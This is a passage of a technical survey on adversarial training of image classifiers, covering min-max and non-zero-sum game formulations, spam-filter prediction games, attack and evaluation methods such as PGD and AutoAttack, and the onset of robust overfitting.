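# Non-zero-sum formulations of adversarial training and robust overfitting in classifiers

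## Adversarial examples and the min-max game

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist deliberate tampering with its inputs. During training, an attack program makes small, harmful changes to each input, and the classifier learns to label the changed inputs correctly. Researchers usually write this as a game over a single loss, which the attacker tries to raise and the classifier tries to lower. Classifiers trained this way often become less robust on new data late in training, a problem called robust overfitting. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) attributed this problem to the shared loss and proposed giving each player its own objective.

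### Scores, errors and surrogate losses

Given an input $x$, an image classifier with $K$ classes computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The score of class $j$ is $f_\theta(x)_j$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. Users care about the classification error, or 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true label $y$ and 0 if it matches. The average of this loss over the data is the error rate.

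Gradient descent trains a network by computing how the loss changes when each weight moves slightly, then shifting each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It can't train on the 0-1 loss directly, because a slight change to a weight almost always leaves the top class the same, so the slope is zero. At the rare points where the prediction flips, the loss jumps and has no slope.

Training usually minimises a smooth surrogate for the 0-1 loss, most often cross-entropy. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$, and the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cross-entropy is 0.41 when the first class is correct. A small increase in the correct class's logit slightly lowers this loss, whereas the 0-1 loss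 changes only when the prediction switches between correct and incorrect.

This swap is sound because the surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. When the classifier errs, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the right one, so $p_y \le 1/2$ and the cross-entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is at least 1. When the classifier is right, the cross-entropy is at least 0. (With natural logarithms, the same holds after dividing by 0.69.) So if the average base-2 cross-entropy is 0.05, the error rate on the same data cannot exceed 5%. A high cross-entropy, however, does not imply a high error rate. If ten classes have nearly equal scores and the correct one is just ahead, the prediction is correct but the cross-entropy is about 3.3.

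### Inputs that an attacker has changed

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, dates the discovery of gradient-based attacks on neural networks to about 2013, when groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy found them at roughly the same time. Here, an adversarial example is an input $x+\eta$ that the classifier mislabels even though the change $\eta$ stays within a perturbation budget, $\|\eta\| \le \epsilon$. The most common measure of the change is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single input value.

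Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets each value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Such small changes can be enough to fool a classifier because their effects add up. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each affects the gap between two class scores with a weight of only 0.01, an attacker who moves all of them by the full budget in the harmful direction shifts the gap by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.031$, or nearly 1. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.02.

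Goodfellow prefers a wider definition of adversarial examples, which counts any input built to cause a mistake, however far it is from a natural one. He calls the version with a fixed budget a toy game. This version is practical because the true label stays the same within a small enough radius, so no human has to label the altered picture. The results in this literature are about the fixed-budget version, which he says does not model real security threats.

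### The robust problem and how people solve it

A classifier that resists every allowed change should solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{ \arg\max_j f_\theta(x+\eta)_j \neq y \big\} \Big].$$

The inner maximum equals 1 if at least one allowed perturbation fools the classifier and 0 if none does, so the whole expression is the robust error, the share of inputs on which an ideal attacker succeeds. The 0-1 loss makes both halves intractable for gradient methods. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked instead with

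$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \Big],$$

where $L$ is a surrogate, in practice cross-entropy. This became the standard form of adversarial training. It carries a guarantee of its own: if the inner maximum is small enough for some input, no allowed perturbation can fool the classifier there. But that needs the true maximum, and for a deep network an attack only approximates it.

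The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss: $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and returns to the allowed range after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

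Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps as common settings, which is PGD-10. Suppose a colour value was 100 in the original picture, so it may lie between 92 and 108, and the attack has brought it to 107. If the gradient there is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. Another value that started at 100 and is now 97 has a negative gradient, so it moves to 95 and needs no correction. If a third value is still at its original 254, a positive gradient would take it to 256, but colour values end at 255, so it stops there. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a tiny slope moves a value as far as a steep one. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, enough to carry a value across the full range, which is 16 wide.

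Mądry and colleagues preferred several steps because networks they trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness to PGD. They also checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions. For five images each from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, they started the attack from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. This evidence concerns the value of the cross-entropy, which PGD tries to maximize.

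For the outer problem, Madry and colleagues computed the weight gradient at the perturbed inputs, treating those inputs as fixed even though changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner problem has a single maximiser. They acknowledged that these conditions do not hold exactly for their networks, and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

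### Who wants what, and who moves first

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so one payoff function describes both. The min-max problem above is such a game, with $L$ as the payoff. In a non-zero-sum game, the players' objectives are not exact opposites, and Goodfellow pointed out that many realistic attacks are of this sort. For example, an intruder at a face-recognition lock benefits only from being mistaken for someone with access, while the defender wants as few errors of any kind as possible. Goodfellow also distinguished the function that defines the game, normally an error rate, from the loss used to train the network, which people choose partly because it is differentiable. Standard adversarial training uses the training loss for both purposes.

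A bilevel problem is a more general way of writing such situations. It is an optimisation problem with a second one as its constraint, which Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, write as

$$\min_u f(u, v^*(u)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^*(u) = \arg\min_v g(u,v),$$

with the letters changed here to avoid a clash with the images. Set $g = -f$ and the min-max problem comes back, so the zero-sum game is a special case. The gradient of the upper objective has two parts, $\nabla_u f + [\nabla_u v^*]^\top \nabla_v f$, and the second accounts for the way the lower player's answer shifts when $u$ does. In the zero-sum case, under Danskin's conditions, that part contributes nothing. When $f$ and $g$ are different objectives it generally does contribute, and an algorithm has to estimate it or leave it out.

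The solution also depends on the order of play. If both players choose at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. If one player commits first and the other sees that choice before answering, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the option that leaves it best off after the follower's best reply. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) illustrate the difference in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* with the payoff $\sin(x+y)$, which one player minimises through $x$ and the other maximises through $y$. At every point, at least one player can do better by moving, so without randomisation there is no Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists for either order of play, with a payoff of 1 if the maximiser moves second and −1 if the minimiser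 does.

In adversarial training, the classifier is the leader and the attacker is the follower. The minimum over $\theta$ is outside the maximum, so the attacker chooses $\eta$ after seeing the weights. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) proved that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium for networks of a fixed structure with bounded weights, and that the classifier's strategy in that equilibrium solves the min-max training problem.

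They also give a small example in which committing first puts a player at a disadvantage. The row player wants a low payoff and the column player a high one, and the payoffs are 0 and −1/2 in the first row and −1 and 0 in the second. If the row player commits first, the column player can get 0 whichever row is chosen. If the column player commits first, its better choice is the second column, and the payoff is −1/2. Simultaneous play with randomised choices gives an expected payoff of −1/3. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states that order stops mattering when the min-max and max-min values are equal, in which case every Stackelberg equilibrium is also a saddle point, but this equality is not guaranteed for deep networks.

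Moving first is harder for the defender, but it is the right case to study if attackers can inspect a finished model. Goodfellow notes that the "white-box" setting, in which the attacker has full access to the model, implies that the defender moved first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, as happened with the distorted text of CAPTCHAs.

In 2026, using the same loss for the attacker and the classifier is still the norm. Gonçalves et al. (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, call adversarial training the most widely used strategy for robustness and define it as a min-max problem with one loss. Even Qiu and colleagues, who study bilevel problems in which the two levels may have different objectives, use cross-entropy at both levels for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with PGD as the attacker.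 This makes the game zero-sum.

### Measuring robustness

The two main figures that papers report are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack. For example, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

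True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. An attack can only find examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A stronger attack finds more of them and lowers the measurement towards the true value. Adding a second attack can never raise the measured accuracy, because any image misclassified under the first attack still counts as an error. The number of steps alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations.

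Croce and Hein's remedy, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. Croce and Hein also changed the loss that the attack maximises. When a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides one difference between logits by another, so rescaling the logits does not affect it. The targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class, and its numerator is the negative margin, the logit of that class minus the logit of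 the correct one.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on cross-entropy;
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn (on CIFAR-10, all of them);
- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models this way and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13. The choice of loss can greatly change the result, as with one CIFAR-10 defence that had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% against APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

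That model was an extreme case. The gaps are smaller on networks from standard adversarial training. Croce and Hein show this for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and *ExGrad* (2026) shows it for a newly trained one, both at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Mądry and colleagues' network, tested by Croce and Hein | Standard adversarial training in *ExGrad* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.14 | 85.74 |
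| PGD-20 | not in the test | 55.21 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 54.49 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28 | 51.86 |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75 | not listed separately |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | not listed separately |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 51.84 |

The networks and training recipes differ between columns, so accuracies are comparable only within a column. Accuracy under AutoAttack is slightly lower than under its strongest single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. In the *ExGrad* column, PGD-20 overestimates the network's robust accuracy by more than three points, which is as large as many of the improvements reported for new training methods. Because of robust overfitting, results also depend on when in training the network is evaluated. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) therefore reports results for two saved models per method: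 the one with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 during training (the best checkpoint) and the one from the final epoch (the last checkpoint).

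## Games in which attacker and classifier had different objectives, 2009 to 2022

Researchers gave attacker and classifier different objectives fourteen years before Robey and colleagues did, starting with spam filtering. A spammer gains nothing by getting past the filter if the message can no longer persuade anyone to buy, so there is a limit to how much a spammer will rewrite it.

Suppose a spam message scores 8 and the filter blocks every message that scores above a threshold $t$. The spammer gains 2.5 if the message arrives, but loses 1 for each point taken off the score, because the advertisement becomes harder to read. With $t = 5$ the spammer would have to lose 3 to gain 2.5, so they leave the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. Any threshold below 5.5 also stops this message. A more pessimistic defender might plan for an attacker who will lower the score by up to 6 points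 however much they lose, which this spammer would never do. That attacker can bring the message down to 2, so the threshold has to be below 2. If 1% of honest mail scores above 5 and 10% scores above 2, the pessimistic defender blocks about ten times as much honest mail as a defender who sets $t = 5$.

The order of play also matters. If the filter commits first, a threshold just under 5.5 stops the spam while blocking as little honest mail as possible. If both sides choose at once, no pair of fixed choices is stable. Against an unaltered message at 8, the filter does best with a threshold just under 8, which spares more honest mail. The spammer then does better by lowering the message's score slightly, and the filter responds by lowering its threshold. This repeats until the threshold drops below 5.5, where rewriting is no longer worthwhile for the spammer. The message then returns to 8,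 and the filter raises its threshold to just under 8 again.

### Separate costs for filter and sender

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer studied games in which a spam filter and a sender move at the same time and each minimises its own objective. The filter is linear. It represents a message as a vector $x$ of the words it contains and computes the score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds one weight per word. A positive score means spam. The sender replaces each training message $x_i$ with an altered version $\dot{x}_i$. Each player's objective is a loss summed over the messages plus a regulariser, a penalty that grows with the size of that player's move.

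A later version, Nash logistic regression, has these costs for the filter and the sender:

$$\sum_i c_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\, w\cdot \dot{x}_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_F}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad \sum_i c'_i \log\big(1+e^{w\cdot \dot{x}_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i \|\dot{x}_i - x_i\|^2.$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, $n$ is the number of messages, and the factors $c_i$ and $c'_i$ can give some messages more weight than others. The filter's loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy. The sender represents everyone who sends mail, including legitimate senders, and its loss is small whenever a message passes the filter. The last term penalizes the sender for distorting the text.

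On honest mail the two losses are identical, since both players want it delivered. On spam they conflict but are not exact opposites. If a spam message already scores −4 and gets through the filter, lowering its score by another point would raise the filter's loss by 0.99, so a zero-sum attacker would still want to do it. But it would reduce the sender's loss by only 0.01, which is unlikely to outweigh the penalty for distorting the message further.

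Brückner and Scheffer gave conditions under which a game of this sort has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because if there are two and each player picks a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Their proof turned out to be wrong. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, explained that Kanzow had found the flaw in 2010. The proof split a matrix of second derivatives into parts, checked that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the same held for the sum. That doesn't follow when the matrices are not symmetric. For example,

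$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has the eigenvalues 12 and −8.

The corrected theorem, published in a journal as Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), requires stronger assumptions. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the regularisers are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For uniqueness, the two losses must also have the same curvature at every score, and the product of the penalty weights must be large enough. A further condition applies to the cost factors, which the squared-distance penalty satisfies. For Nash logistic regression with equally weighted messages, $\rho_F\,\rho_S \ge 1$ is sufficient. Strong penalties keep each player's reaction to the other small, which prevents the players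 from reacting to each other endlessly, as they do in the example above.

The bound is not tight. In experiments by Brückner and colleagues, runs from different starting points reached the same equilibrium even when the penalties were a factor of 4 below the bound. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

### A filter that moves first

A spammer who can probe a filter before writing the message is better described as a follower. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the filter the leader, so training becomes a bilevel problem with the sender's reply as the lower level. If the sender has several equally good replies, the filter is trained against the one that is worst for the filter.

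Even bilevel problems in which everything is linear are NP-hard, so Brückner and Scheffer concentrated on senders whose best reply has a simple form. The sender's loss depends only on the score and its penalty only on the distance moved, so the cheapest way to lower the score is to move the message directly against $w$. If the sender's loss is simply the score itself and all messages count equally, the reply is

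$$\dot{x} = x - \frac{w}{\rho_S},$$

and the score falls by $\|w\|^2/\rho_S$. With $\|w\|^2 = 4$ and $\rho_S = 8$, every message loses half a point.

The filter can therefore predict the attack exactly. After the attack, the message's score is $w \cdot x - \|w\|^2/\rho_S$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is $x - 2w/\rho_S$. Treating the altered message as fixed would give only $x - w/\rho_S$, which omits half of the correction. The other half arises because larger weights also give the sender a larger reward for altering the message. That half is the second part of the bilevel gradient, and it vanishes in zero-sum games under Danskin's conditions.

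If the filter uses the hinge loss, the result is a known type of support vector machine (SVM) with uneven margins. An ordinary SVM has a target margin of 1 from the decision boundary for both classes. Here the target is $1+\kappa$ for spam and $1-\kappa$ for legitimate mail, where $\kappa = \|w\|^2/\rho_S$. As the sender's penalty weight $\rho_S$ grows, $\kappa$ goes to zero and the classifier approaches an ordinary SVM.

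### Did the different objectives help?

In their 2009 experiments, Brückner and Scheffer used 65,000 public and 40,000 private emails in chronological order. They trained each filter on 200 messages drawn from the oldest 6,000 and measured how well it ranked later spam above legitimate mail. The filters that allowed for an attacker did significantly better than an ordinary SVM or logistic regression. But the Nash filter did slightly worse on the public emails than a filter that assumed a zero-sum attacker, and the two did not differ significantly on the private emails.

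The result changed in a second experiment, where the players had different stakes. The email provider paid to store every message it did not delete, in proportion to the message's size, while the spammer gave each spam message equal weight. For a given share of legitimate mail delivered, the Nash filter needed less storage than all the others at almost every threshold, often by several standard errors. Taking storage costs into account improved the SVM and logistic regression, but they still did worse than the Nash filter, so its advantage did not come only from accounting for those costs.

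The Stackelberg paper has the cleaner comparison. Brückner and Scheffer trained three filters with the same loss against different senders: one whose loss was the exact opposite of the filter's, one with the linear loss and one with the logistic loss. They used four collections of 75,496 to 169,612 emails, trained each filter on samples of 200 spam and 200 non-spam messages, and divided the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive periods, which gives 80 comparisons for any pair of filters. They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

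The filter trained against the logistic sender was significantly better than the worst-case filter in 48 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. The filter trained against the linear sender was significantly better in 46 and significantly worse in 17. The worst-case version needed a different solution method because its two losses cannot both be convex, so the sender's objective was not quite the only difference. Who moved first seems to have mattered much less. The logistic Stackelberg filter was significantly better than Nash logistic regression in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50.

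All of this mail was already in an archive, so its writers were reacting to the filters of the time, not to the ones under test. The results show that the game-based filters performed better as spam changed over the years, but they don't establish that spammers minimise the model's cost function. Brückner and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which a simulated sender played the equilibrium strategy. The table gives the F-measures for ordinary and Nash logistic regression.

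| Email collection | Unaltered mail, ordinary | Unaltered mail, Nash | Altered mail, ordinary | Altered mail, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter always does better against the attack it was designed for and always does worse when there is no attack. On the email provider's mail, it loses 0.033 without the attack and gains 0.013 with it, so it is worth using only if the chance of facing the attacking sender is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the break-even point is about 14%.

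A defender also has to know the attacker's objective well enough to specify it. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the sender's penalty weight $\rho_S$ from the most recent training mail, but it had almost no effect on performance there and a much larger effect on the later test mail. They eventually fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression. The advantage of the game-based filters also shrank as the training set grew, and one of the two algorithms for finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

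On the archived mail, Nash logistic regression beat a zero-sum filter called FDROP in 22 comparisons and lost in 4. These results don't isolate the effect of unequal objectives, because the two attackers also had different moves available. FDROP's attacker could only delete words, up to 25 per message, whereas the Nash sender could also add them. On the email provider's mail, the Nash sender added an average of 22.5 words per spam message and deleted 31.2.

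### Randomised play

When no pair of fixed choices is stable, as in the threshold example, players can randomise. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, called the zero-sum assumption "too pessimistic" and built a game in which the defender may use any classifier, including random mixtures. An attacker who chooses pattern $v$ receives a reward $R(v)$ and loses $c_d$ if the classifier detects the attack. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for false alarms on ordinary users.

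In equilibrium the defender needs only classifiers that flag everything above some level of reward to the attacker, and picks the level at random. Suppose the possible rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and detection costs 4. Over the range where the attacker mixes, the chance of detection then rises by a quarter with each extra unit of reward. The expected penalty rises by exactly 1 and cancels the extra gain, leaving the attacker indifferent. The attacker, for its part, imitates ordinary users. Among patterns that the defender sometimes flags and sometimes lets through, it chooses each with probability

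$$\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the defender faces an attacker, $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $P_N(v)$ is how often ordinary users produce the pattern. At this rate, flagging the pattern saves the defender exactly as much as it costs in false alarms.

Dritsoula and colleagues then showed that their game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The false-alarm penalty depends only on the classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff would not change the attacker's decisions, and the two payoffs would then be exact opposites. Brückner and Scheffer had used a similar trick in 2009 for players with opposite losses but separate regularisers. If that game has a unique equilibrium, it is also the min-max solution for the filter's loss plus the filter's regulariser minus the sender's regulariser.

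The cautious defender in the spam example was too pessimistic because it left out the cost of rewriting, which a zero-sum payoff can include. With that cost included, the zero-sum game has the same equilibria as the non-zero-sum game when both players move simultaneously. The equilibria can differ if the filter moves first, because a filter playing the zero-sum version would count the spammer's wasted effort as its own gain and might choose a threshold that encourages more rewriting.

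In this model, the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This assumption fits malicious apps that earn money until the store removes them, but Dritsoula and colleagues note that it does not fit spam that pays only if the filter lets it through.

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, added randomness to the earlier spam games. The classifier draws the filter's weights from a bell-shaped distribution, the attacker draws the altered messages from another, and each chooses the mean and spread of its own. The classifier's loss is the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is its score. The attacker's loss is $\max(0, 1 + y f(x))$ plus a squared-distance penalty, so the attacker has a positive loss whenever the classifier is right. The game always has an equilibrium, but it may not be unique. They did not force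 uniqueness because that would have required stronger penalties, which would have weakened the simulated attacker and allowed the classifier to keep a looser boundary.

Their experiments tested the spam-game approach against a harsher attack, in which the attacker knew the classifier and pushed the score down as far as a limit on the total change allowed, with no other costs. They measured the share of attacks detected when the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate items. On TREC 2007 spam, only the randomised method and InvarSVM, which trains against a worst-case attacker, improved on an ordinary SVM as the attack grew stronger. The Nash SVM of Brückner and colleagues, which has a non-zero-sum attacker, did not. The same two methods were also more robust than the Nash SVM at detecting malware in PDF files, though slightly worse without an attack. On handwritten digits the results were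 mixed.

This test suits a zero-sum method because its attacker tries to damage the classifier as much as possible. Rota Bulò and colleagues offered another explanation for the spam result. Both successful methods had spread their weights more evenly over the words, so an attacker had to change more words to move the score. By that explanation, the form of the final classifier mattered more than whether its training game was zero-sum.

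### Separate losses in training neural networks

Researchers working on image classifiers adopted this harsher attacker, which sees the weights, can make any change within the budget $\epsilon$ without penalty, and has no sales message to preserve. Their methods differed in the losses that the attacker and the trainer used during training. In the formulas below, $p(x)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities for input $x$, $x' = x+\eta$ is the attacked input, and $L$ is again cross-entropy.

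**TRADES.** Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided robust error into mistakes on clean inputs and correct answers that an allowed change can overturn. TRADES has one term for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big) \Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, measures how far the distribution $q$ is from $p$, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The attacker maximises the divergence, while the trainer minimises the whole expression. Because the attacker cannot affect the clean term, maximising the divergence also maximises the whole expression. TRADES is therefore strictly a zero-sum game, with a different payoff from that of standard adversarial training.

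A game can be zero-sum even if its payoff is a poor proxy for the error rate. The TRADES attacker, for example, maximizes the divergence between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images, which sometimes means correcting a mistake. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2 on the clean image. Raising this to 0.9 corrects the mistake and produces a divergence of 1.36, while lowering it to 0.05 produces a divergence of only 0.14. The TRADES attacker would therefore choose the first attack, and a cross-entropy attacker would choose the second.

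**MART.** In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Yisen Wang and colleagues (2020) kept the standard attacker, which maximises $-\log p_y(x')$, and changed the trainer's loss to

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

The second term penalises a high probability for the highest-scoring wrong class. The third penalises differences between the predictions on the clean and attacked inputs, and has more weight when the network is less confident in the right class on the clean input.

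This game is not zero-sum because the attacker ignores two of the three terms in the trainer's loss, which can affect which example it picks. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and one allowed change to the input gives the classes probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, while another gives 0.32, 0.68 and 0. The attacker picks the first change because it gives the correct class a lower probability. But the first two terms of the trainer's loss add up to 1.63 for the first change and 2.28 for the second. Unless the third term reverses the order, the trainer learns from an example that does not maximize its own loss.

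**Friendly adversarial training.** Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, went further and made the attacker partly cooperative. It looks for the least harmful example that the network still gets wrong:

$$\min_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta,x',y) - \min_j L(\theta,x',j) \ge \rho.$$

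With a positive $\rho$, the constraint requires some wrong class to beat the correct one by a set margin. The trainer then minimises $L(\theta, x', y)$ at the example found. Both players minimise the same loss and conflict only over the constraint, so the game is far from zero-sum. In practice, the attacker runs PGD and stops early. If an image of a ship is first classified as a "frog" at step 3 and the setting allows one extra step, the attack ends at step 4 instead of continuing to step 10. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for all its steps.

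A friendly attacker does as well as a standard attacker when measured by the 0-1 loss. Suppose the allowed changes to an image in a two-class problem can lower the probability of the correct class to 0.45 or 0.02. A standard attacker chooses 0.02, which gives a cross-entropy of 3.91. If 0.45 satisfies the margin, a friendly attacker chooses it instead, and the cross-entropy is 0.80. Either choice causes one error. With a small enough margin, a friendly attacker would succeed on every image where success is possible, if it could solve its problem exactly.

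**Bilevel fast training.** Yihua Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, wrote adversarial training as a bilevel problem in which the attacker's loss need not be the negative of the trainer's. For a cheap attack they replaced the attacker's loss with a linear approximation around a starting point $z$ and added a quadratic penalty. If the attack loss is $-L$, the attacker maximises

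$$(\eta-z)^\top \nabla_x L(\theta,x+z,y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\eta-z\|^2,$$

and the trainer minimises $L(\theta, x+\eta^*(\theta), y)$, where $\eta^*(\theta)$ is the attacker's answer. The answer is a single gradient step, $z + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_x L$, followed by a projection back into the allowed range. The trainer's gradient includes the way this step changes with the weights. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient have no such term, because a sign stays constant under small changes in the weights, except at the points where it flips.

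Because of the approximation and the penalty, the attacker's objective is not the exact opposite of the trainer's even when the attack loss is $-L$, so the game the algorithm solves is not strictly zero-sum.

### Two meanings of "non-zero-sum"

Apart from the projection, the attack in bilevel fast training has the same form as the spammer's reply in the 2011 game. Both are a single gradient step whose length is inversely proportional to a penalty weight. In the spam game, the penalty represents what a spammer loses by garbling an advertisement, so a wrong penalty would misdescribe real spammers. Bilevel fast training uses the penalty to make the attacker's reply unique and easy to compute, without assuming that a real attacker would lose anything by moving away from $z$.

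In the spam games, the conflict itself is non-zero-sum, because the real attacker wants something other than the defender's loss. In MART, friendly adversarial training and bilevel fast training, the conflict that the defender cares about is still zero-sum, because the attacker succeeds exactly when the classifier makes an error. Only the losses that the attacker and classifier use in training differ. The 2023 proposal of Robey and colleagues belongs with these methods.

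Games that model real attackers and games used to train neural networks need different evidence. Judging a spam game requires knowing what spammers want, and a filter that is weak against an attacker with unlimited patience may still be the right choice if no such attacker exists. A neural network's training loss is not a prediction of how real attackers behave, so a classifier trained against a weaker attack must still be tested against the strongest one available within the budget.

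## Robust overfitting and the first remedies, 2020 to 2022

By 2020, papers on TRADES and several other methods had reported higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training achieved. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting and found that standard adversarial training could match these methods if it was stopped before the overfitting began.

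### The learning curve

Their main experiment repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues on a Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the width of the basic design. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and used PGD-10 with the usual budget and step size. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

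Shortly after the first drop, robust error on the test images reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Error on clean test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4% between the same two points, so the problem was not visible in clean accuracy.

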